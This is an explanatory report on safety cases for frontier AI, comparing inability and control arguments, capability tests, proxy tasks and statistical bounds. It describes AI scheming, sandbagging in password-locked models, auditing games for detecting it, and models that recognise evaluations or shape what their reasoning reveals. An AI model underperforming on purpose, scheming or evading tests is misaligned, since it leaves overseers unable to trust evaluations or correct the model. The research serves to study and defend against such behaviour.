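# Inability arguments and control arguments in AI safety cases

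## What is a safety case, and what do inability and control arguments each claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use over a stated period. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. More recently, researchers, governments and AI developers have begun working out how to write them for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). A safety case can rest on either of two kinds of argument even when nobody knows how the system is inclined to behave. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards such as monitoring or isolation would prevent the system from causing the harm, even if it tried.

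Safety cases entered formal use in the UK nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Regulators in sectors such as energy and transport had traditionally asked companies to follow fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did little to make developers examine the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Under a safety case, reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Practitioners mostly think they are effective, while some critics warn that a poor case gives false assurance.

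### What the case has to pin down

Before arguing that a system is safe, a developer must specify the system, its use, the period covered, which outcomes are unacceptable, and what probability of them is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework that much later work builds on. In this framework, the system includes the AI models, the ordinary software and the people who operate them. The period is called a deployment window, and extending the window requires a new assessment. A catastrophe is large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer must then show that the estimated probability of the system causing a catastrophe during the window is below a threshold, for which the paper gives 0.1% as an example.

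That figure is only an illustration, and others are very different. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that sets the unacceptable level at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If the deployment window lasts a year, this is ten thousand times stricter than 0.1%. Neither group presents its number as the right one. The UK has no official number either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants government, answerable to Parliament, to decide what risk society should accept.

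Google DeepMind, for example, left some of the five items vague in its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company had described it only as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and had left society to judge which harms qualify. The reviewers therefore adopted their own definition of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools and memory attached to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all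 of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. The reviewers also wanted an account of what would make the case lapse, since developers actively try to build some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. They also could not establish whether the case had informed a real decision or was a research exercise.

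The use matters because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. Such a company would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model, which it could build into its own control argument, but developers do not currently supply these.

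Safety engineers start a case when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly address the decision to deploy. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one of many steps. Some developers have started to address earlier stages. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can easily be made as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

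### Inability, control and the two alternatives

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could offer into four types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber stands for the AI system and the theft for the catastrophe. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, so the diamond would be safe even on an open table. In a control argument, the robber is a capable adult who is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free but is someone who does not steal. In a deference argument, the owner accepts the word of the head of a security firm that the diamond is secure, much as people might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have good reason to believe.

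They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* that existing models lacked the capabilities to pose severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. It added that much more capable models might need other arguments.

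An inability argument covers every setting the system could realistically end up in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, or a public release after which anyone can modify the model. A control argument covers only the settings in which the safeguards are in place and working. Because the inability argument covers those settings too, a true inability claim makes the corresponding control claim true, but the reverse does not hold. If a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them elsewhere, a sound inability argument still applies to the copy, but a control argument does not. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a precondition for control arguments.

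The distinction between inability and control arguments can be unclear in practice. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) allows an inability argument to be limited to one deployment. Its example is a model with superhuman persuasion skills that is used only as a classifier and can output only category labels. Under the definitions used here, that is a control argument, because the claim holds only while the model is kept in that role.

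Control arguments also contain inability claims, because the developer has to show that neither the system nor its users can get past the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* similarly says that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse must still argue that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally.

Neither argument depends on the system's good intentions. In an inability argument, the system lacks the means to cause a catastrophe even if it is disposed to cause one. In a control argument, the developer assumes that some of the models and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and asks whether they would succeed. An AI system treated this way is called untrusted. Trustworthiness arguments, by contrast, depend directly on how the system is disposed to behave, and deference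 arguments depend on whether the AI adviser is trustworthy. An inability argument rests mostly on premises about whether tests reveal what a system can do, and a control argument adds premises about the safeguards and the people who try to break them.

### Scheming risk as three factors

Balesni and colleagues apply these ideas to scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit by an AI system of goals its developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

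P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The first factor is the probability that the system is able to scheme, which means recognising that overseers with opposing goals have influence over it, and then biding its time, evading them or changing their goals. The second is the probability that a system with this ability will have goals worth hiding and act on them. The third is the probability that its scheming leads to an outcome the safety case rules out.

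| Argument | Factor it lowers | Reason the factor would be low |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to scheme | P(can scheme) | The system cannot reason strategically about its overseers |
| Trustworthiness | P(will scheme, given that it can) | Training or testing gives grounds to think it would not |
| Inability to do harm | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes) | The system lacks the skills, even without restrictions |
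| Control | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes) | The safeguards stop it |

Inability can therefore lower two factors in the formula. A system might be unable to plan a deception, or it might be able to plan one but be too poor at hacking or sabotage to do serious damage. Control also lowers the second factor, but through safeguards.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a new system can scheme, a 2% chance that it will if it can, and a 5% chance that its scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome. The overall chance of an unacceptable outcome from scheming is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, which is half of the 0.1% threshold.

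That result depends heavily on the 2%, which is an estimate of the system's intentions. Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment (making a system's goals match those its developers intend) too young to be the main support of a safety case. If a developer doesn't rely on alignment at all, the middle factor becomes 1 and the risk becomes 0.5 × 1 × 0.05 = 2.5%, twenty-five times the threshold. To get back under 0.1% through control or inability to do harm, the developer would have to show that scheming succeeds less than 0.2% of the time, or less than 0.1% if the system can certainly scheme. Inability to scheme could be enough on its own, but only if the evidence put P(can scheme) itself below 0.1%.

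Nobody can currently measure these factors that precisely. Balesni and colleagues warn that numerical estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, and they offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning. Multiplying the factors also calls for caution because tests of what the system can do inform both the first and the third. If those tests miss some of the system's ability, both estimates could be too low at once.

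The formula also covers only scheming, and a system that cannot scheme may still be dangerous. Balesni and colleagues note that a malicious person could train a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case raised a similar objection using accidents from outside AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses exceeded it, and they resulted from access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary checks, not from concealment. A developer who has shown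 that a model cannot scheme therefore still needs a separate argument that addresses mistakes.

### Misuse by people

Misuse needs a different calculation, and Balesni and colleagues leave it out of theirs. The harmful intention now belongs to a user, and for a widely available system the developer has to assume that some users will have it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate the expected harm per year from people with little expertise as

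R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage per successful attempt. The chance of success after investing time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world with the AI system and for a world without it. The difference, called uplift, is the risk the system adds.

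This example again uses invented figures: ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success. If the average chance of success is 0.1% without the AI system, the expected number of deaths is 10 a year. If an unrestricted system would raise the chance to 0.5%, expected deaths rise to 50, an uplift of 40. Safeguards that bring the chance down to 0.12% reduce the uplift to 2. In this model, they do so by making the same progress take longer, so fewer people persist. An inability argument would fail here because it needs the unrestricted figure to be close to the baseline, whereas a control argument needs only the safeguarded figure to be close.

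Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It estimates expected harm, whereas the scheming formula gives a probability, so the 2 deaths a year in this example cannot be added to the 0.05% in the earlier one. A developer facing both threats needs either a separate limit for each or a common unit of harm.

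## How do capability tests become an argument that a system cannot do harm?

Testing directly whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so developers test something safer and reason from the result. Clymer and colleagues break this reasoning into steps. The developer names an unacceptable outcome, lists strategies by which people or the system itself could bring it about, and designs a proxy task for each strategy. A proxy task is a safe task chosen so that a system that fails it could not carry out the dangerous one. Evaluators then push the system to do its best. If it still fails, the developer concludes that it could not carry out that strategy, and if this holds for every strategy, that it could not cause the outcome.

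Clymer and colleagues illustrate the steps with these examples:

| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use the system to develop a biological weapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development |
| The system acquires destructive power by itself | It earns money and copies itself across the internet | Use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs |
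| The system steals the weights of more powerful, misaligned systems | It gets into the developer's servers through the network | Identify weaknesses in login procedures, given the relevant information |

If every system that can do a dangerous task can also do a proxy task, then a system that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one. Passing the proxy task proves much less. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions about weapons as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

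This makes choosing the task a trade-off. Failure on an easy proxy task is convincing evidence of inability, but many harmless systems will pass it, and their developers then lose the inability argument. A harder task keeps the argument available for longer, but a system that fails it is more likely to be able to do the harm anyway. Even the examples in the table leave gaps. A system that cannot open a Mechanical Turk account might earn money another way, and one that scores 45% on the weapons questions might know the facts that a terrorist lacks.

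### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard inability argument as six premises:

1. A red team has identified strategies that people or the system could use to cause the outcome if the system were unrestricted.
2. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after further training to do them.
4. Such training reliably brings out the ability to do the tasks, if the system has it.
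5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and AI systems that might look for them.

The test itself shows only that the system failed. The developer needs other evidence for the remaining premises.

The list of strategies comes from threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack or accident could unfold. Balesni and colleagues recommend consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the analysis as research advances, but they note that no agreed procedure exists for ensuring the analysis is complete. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will always miss something, so the developer has to argue only that the team is competitive with the people it is meant to anticipate. This requires working out who those people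 are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be.

Outsiders may also find better ways to use the same model. Much of what a model can do depends on scaffolding, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work, and on techniques such as prompting it to reason step by step. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a task. The developer can respond by showing that the system is so far from being dangerous that better scaffolding would not make it so. Or the developer can watch for better methods and withdraw the system if necessary, though withdrawal is possible only if the weights are secure. The system might also devise a strategy of its own, and the main evidence against that comes from tests of its planning ability.

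Developers can show that the proxy tasks are relevant by comparing test scores with performance in more realistic settings, or by asking experts whether the tasks require the same skills as the real activity. Balesni and colleagues consider some mismatch between the tests and real use unavoidable, because certain abilities might appear only when a system interacts with millions of people and other AI systems, and no test can fully reproduce those conditions.

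The premise about the deployment window is a claim about the system's future abilities. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that cannot develop biological weapons at first, but continues to train on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out the missing steps. Developers can repeat the tests after release, or forecast abilities from the amount of computing power used in training. A system can also change between testing and release. Google DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran only limited additional tests on the final version, after general evaluations had shown no material change in capability.

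The argument works only if all six premises are true. If a developer is 95% confident in each premise and the premises are independent, the developer should be only about 74% confident in the whole argument, because 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. The remaining 26% is the probability that the argument fails to rule out a catastrophe. This is not the probability of a catastrophe, since a system may be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is flawed.

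### Why evaluators train the system on demonstrations

How much a failed test shows depends on how likely the system was to fail if it did have the ability. Suppose that evaluators initially see a 20% chance that a system has some dangerous ability, and that a system without the ability always fails. If simple prompting would miss the ability 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the system has it to

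(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If a better elicitation method would miss the ability only 5% of the time when it is present, the same failed test lowers the chance that the system has it to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why the elicitation method matters as much as the score.

Failure under prompting is fairly weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, because evaluators can try only a small share of the possible prompts, and a careful prompt sometimes improves performance greatly. Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, which is that it strengthens only what earns a reward. If the system never succeeds by chance, training has no success to strengthen, so continued failure may mean only that the system never came across an approach that works.

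In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators do the task themselves, record what they did and train the system to reproduce it. The demonstrations contain the approach, so the system does not have to discover it. If the system still fails on similar tasks, it most likely lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues (2024) therefore called supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for inability arguments. They recommended using other methods as well, but giving less weight to those methods' failures to elicit the ability.

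Supervised fine-tuning can still miss an ability. Clymer and colleagues note that the demonstrations may be too few or too similar, or that training may fail to find a good solution. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training, which is related to sandbagging. The system may also be better at an approach that the demonstrations do not contain. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that can solve hard physics problems either by deriving exact answers or by writing a simulation. If the demonstrations contain only derivations, training makes the model less likely to try simulations, so a model that is better at simulation would look weaker than it is.

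Balesni and colleagues also require the demonstrations to come from someone at least as capable as the system would be at its best. This requirement becomes harder to meet as systems overtake the people who write the demonstrations. The training tasks should also closely resemble the test tasks, which is easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions. In a task with many steps, however, the system's own earlier actions can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered.

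Outsiders may also have better training data than the evaluators. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on that database could bring out abilities that the developer's own data did not. They suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a moderate improvement by such an actor would not be enough to cause the harm.

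### A worked example from cybersecurity

Goemans and colleagues show how a developer could assemble these pieces into an argument that a system lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. The broadest claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't define "unacceptable" numerically, because linking test scores to a numerical risk threshold would suggest precision that nobody can currently achieve.

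Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Developers can list conventional attacks from experience and test for them, but they cannot design tests for attacks that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. This part of the case depends on the developer's conduct rather than on what the system is unable to do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives against withdrawing a product. Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn at all, because anyone can download and copy them.

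The template then splits conventional attacks into specific threats, each combining an actor, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Developers should test at least the threats that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easier for people are also easier for AI systems, which may not be true.

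In the main example, the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant uses security skills to find text hidden in a target computer system. Evaluators can score these automatically by checking whether the participant found the text. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another exploiting them. The developer claims that the system would not raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up.

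This claim requires scores for people as well as for the AI system. Suppose that non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts using the AI system solve 18%, the claim holds by a wide margin. If they solve 38%, it still holds, but a slightly better prompt could make it false. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set these baselines by experiment, but they warn that volunteers in a study may not share real attackers' motivation or constraints.

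Evaluators can give people access to the system, as in this illustration, or have the system attempt the exercises with little or no help. They may need to do both, because a skilled attacker could achieve more by building an automated agent from the model than by chatting with it. A study of people using a chatbot would then understate the danger.

Expert judgement enters at nearly every step:

| Step | Available evidence | What experts still have to judge |
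|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threats | Past attacks, earlier research, advice from governments | Whether the list includes the easiest serious threats |
| Choosing the proxy tasks | Comparison with the steps of a real attack | Whether failing the exercises means failing at the attack |
| Setting thresholds | Scores of people with different skills | How real attackers would score |
| Choosing the type of test | Existing practice, outside review | Whether the tests cover the ways an attacker would use the system |
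| Eliciting ability | Records of prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Whether further effort would bring large gains |

The judgement about proxy tasks is probably the hardest. Goemans and colleagues define them as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, but the argument holds only if failing the tasks implies that the threat is of no concern. A correlation allows exceptions, and a single exception could cause a catastrophe. Developers may also be tempted to choose tasks on which their system does badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend outside validation or an external standard.

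The judgements can come from very few people. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years to estimate how much its models could reduce the cost of such attacks. For each attack, it asked one or two experts to estimate the cost of every phase. Two experts can easily share a mistaken assumption, though developers may have no better source.

The template also assumes some claims without supporting evidence. One is that the choice of tasks and thresholds covers everything relevant to whether the proxies are adequate. Another is that the only important reasons a test would understate ability are insufficient effort by evaluators and sandbagging by the system. Goemans and colleagues also note that the template measures increases in skill but not in volume. An attacker who remains a novice but can make a hundred times as many attempts would not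 cross the apprentice threshold.

### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose that evaluators run a proxy task n times and the system fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability of success p, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

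The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no successes in 300 attempts, the bound is about 1% per attempt. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 failures alone do not show that.

In the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, Google's evaluators gave 11 tests of situational awareness to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. The model failed all 50 attempts at each of eight tests, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on its success rate for each one. Pooling all 400 attempts gives a bound of about 0.75% on the average success rate across the eight, but the rate on any one of them could still be close to 6%.

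A 1% chance per attempt might sound small. However, if people make 500 independent attempts once the system is in use, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A system can therefore fail three hundred times in a row in testing and still be almost certain to succeed in use. This overstates the danger if the proxy task is much easier than the harmful one, because an attacker then needs more than success at the proxy. But a developer who relies on the failures alone has to use the bound.

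Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example threshold. To keep the chance of any success in 500 attempts below that, p would have to be below about 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. Showing this with 95% confidence from failed attempts alone would take about 1.5 million failures in a row. For 99.9% confidence the bound is about 6.9/n, so the developer would need roughly 3.5 million. That many attempts might be feasible for a short question with automatic scoring, but would be very expensive for a task that takes an AI agent hours, and close to impossible for an experiment with human volunteers.

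The calculation also depends on what counts as an attempt. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 13 newer cybersecurity challenges, and the model solved none from start to finish. If the 13 were a random sample from a larger class of challenges, the 95% upper bound on the share of that class it could solve would be about 21%. Running the same 13 again would give more information only about chance variation on those challenges, not about challenges outside the set.

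Running more attempts also cannot correct an error that all of them share. If evaluators use the same inadequate scaffolding 300 times, the system may fail every time, yet an outsider with better scaffolding may succeed on the first try. The 3/n bound applies only to the system as the evaluators set it up. It accounts for chance in sampling, but the main doubts about an inability argument concern the choice of task, the quality of elicitation and what happens after the test.

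### Measuring the margin of safety

Because of these doubts, an inability argument depends mainly on the margin of safety, which is the measured gap between what a system can do and what the harm would require. A system that narrowly fails a dangerous task and one that fails even a far easier version may both score zero out of 300, but the conclusion would still hold after better prompting, new scaffolding or a few months of progress only for the second system. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

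Easier versions of a dangerous task can show how far a system is from being able to do it. Clymer and colleagues propose arranging tasks by difficulty, with an autonomous cyberattack in the real world at the top. Evaluators find the hardest version the system can do, and the margin is the gap between that version and the dangerous task. Ideally, they would measure the margin on a continuous scale so that they could see it shrink from one model to the next, which they couldn't see from repeated scores of zero on the hardest task.

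The developer can then add allowances for possible errors to the score and check whether the total stays below the threshold. In the earlier illustration, non-experts using the system solved 18% of the exercises, and apprentices solved 40%, which serves as the threshold. Suppose that better elicitation might add 8 percentage points, improvements during the deployment window another 6, and sampling error 3. The total is 35%, so the argument holds, with 5 points left for anything the developer overlooked. If the initial score were 25%, the total would be 42% and the argument would fail, even though the measured score was well below the threshold. Developers can estimate some of these allowances from past experience. Balesni and colleagues, for instance, suggest extrapolating from past improvements in elicitation techniques.

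Evaluators can also divide a difficult task into smaller steps and estimate the success rate for each. Balesni and colleagues mention this approach for tasks on which current models always fail. If a task has ten independent steps and the system succeeds at each one half the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Evaluators need far fewer attempts to measure a 50% success rate than to measure a 0.1% rate directly.

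A safety margin calculated this way can disappear quickly. If the success rate per step rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. At 90% per step, it is 35%. A model that almost always fails the full task may therefore be only one or two generations from completing it regularly. The estimate can also be wrong because it assumes that the steps are independent. A system that recovers from its mistakes may do better than estimated, while one that gets confused by its earlier errors may do worse. Balesni and colleagues cite a published critique of an earlier attempt to estimate success rates in this way.

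Some developers build a safety margin into their rules. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. It sets alert thresholds below these levels to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. To allow for uncertainty in its threat models and tests, the company also applies safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

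In Google DeepMind's November 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older cybersecurity set and none of the 13 in a newer one. The model crossed the alert threshold, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level and kept safeguards in place as a precaution. The results place the model's ability between the difficulty levels of the two sets, but do not show how close it came to solving the newer challenges. Measuring that would require scores for partial progress.

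A margin also depends on where the developer puts the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under an updated framework, which the company described as better calibrated to real-world harm. The new threshold may well be more accurate, but a reader who compares only the two results could wrongly conclude that the newer model was less capable, even though its scores on several biology tests had improved.

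### From inability to scheme to broader assessments

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* judges this evidence by how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the kinds of task tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They gave these judgements in words because numerical estimates would have been highly subjective.

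Later that year, the company gave the tests a smaller role. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "for illustration only", and did not use them as criteria for accepting risk. The Gemini 3 Pro assessment used the stealth and situational awareness tests to supplement its evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers capability tests, monitoring and prevention, and the model's alignment. It also lists the key assumptions behind its overall assessment of loss-of-control risk.

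## When can a failed test hide a real capability?

A system can fail every proxy task and still be able to do the harm. Its score may be too low, either because the evaluators used weak elicitation or because the system was sandbagging. The score may also be accurate but miss the danger, because someone finds a strategy that nobody tested, or because new tools and further training strengthen the system after release. Tests can break down in the opposite way too. Once they are too easy, every strong system passes, and the developer has no failure left to reason from. These problems defeat different premises of the inability argument:

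| Problem | Premise it defeats |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation or sandbagging | Training on the proxy tasks reliably brings out the ability, if the system has it |
| Strategies nobody tested | The red team is good enough at finding strategies |
| Gains after release | The system stays unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window |
| Tests that are too easy | The system fails the proxy tasks |

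A margin of safety gives some protection against weak elicitation, but much less against sandbagging. A sandbagging system can choose to score far below the threshold, which makes the margin look wide. If a system able to solve 45% of a set of exercises deliberately solves only 10%, an allowance of a few percentage points for better elicitation will not cover the difference.

### Sandbagging in models made to underperform

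In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). To test whether elicitation would defeat sandbagging, researchers therefore create models that underperform. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues created password-locked models, which perform below their ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to measure a model's real ability, then check how much of it an elicitation method recovers. In that study, training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability.

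*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tackles the harder problem of identifying which models are sandbagging. AISI ran the exercise with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. The other three were benign and were allowed to score no more than five points below the models they came from. The red team could also give the models harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion.

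A blue team of the same size received the models and their scores without knowing which models were sandbagging. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. It then classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

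Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbaggers to full performance. Training on tasks where a model was not sandbagging did not help, and neither did training intended to stop models refusing requests. Prompting was unreliable. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also flagged benign models.

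Detection remained difficult because a demonstration sometimes improved the benign models too. This matters less for an inability argument, because a developer who trains a system on demonstrations and uses the higher score does not need to know why the score rose. The benign models' gains also strengthen the case for training. One demonstration can hardly have taught them a new skill, so the original test probably understated what they could do because of weak elicitation rather than any intent to deceive.

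False alarms matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a system is deceptive. Suppose that one system in a hundred sandbags, and that a detection method catches 90% of sandbaggers but also flags 30% of benign systems. The probability that a flagged system is really sandbagging is then only

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3%

Training worked on both sandbaggers, but it may not work as well on other systems. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a system that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much open-ended work. Two successes out of two are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a method that works only 22% of the time, since such a method would succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈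 0.05).

On the other hand, real sandbagging might be easier to catch if the system reasons about it in writing. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, relied partly on this in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on whether the results could be misleading. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged the model unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

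Since then, reading a model's reasoning has become a less reliable check. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Systems that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* also reported a case of evaluation awareness, which is a system's recognition that someone is testing it. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure does not show how often the model was sure of this, or how often it behaved differently as a result.

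Evaluators run alignment tests to learn how a system would behave in ordinary use. If the system suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour may show only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is watching.

Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for capability tests, because a system cannot gain a skill by recognising that it is being tested. It can hide a dangerous ability only if the system also underperforms and the evaluators' training fails to undo this. Suppose that a system with the ability suspects a test 96% of the time and underperforms in 5% of those cases, and that training fails to restore its performance in 20% of the cases where it underperforms. The test would then miss the ability for this reason about 1% of the time (0.96 × 0.05 × 0.2). Only the 96% comes from a measurement, which AISI made in alignment tests, so it may not apply to capability tests.

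A system could also threaten an inability argument indirectly, by distorting the evidence that it would not underperform. That evidence includes its behaviour in alignment tests and its written reasoning. A system that suspects it is being tested may adjust its behaviour, and AISI found that models have become better at following requests to control what their reasoning reveals. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. Unless training reliably restores hidden abilities, the developer has to assume something about the system's intentions, even though an inability argument is supposed to hold whatever they are.

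### When strong systems pass the tests

Anthropic's assessments of automated AI research show what happens when tests become too easy. The threat is that AI systems take over so much research and development that technical progress speeds up sharply. Anthropic warns that this could upset the balance of power between nations or, if the systems had dangerous goals, lead to catastrophic harm. In February 2026 the company rated the risk as very low. It considered Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, far from able to fully automate the work needed for research in key fields.

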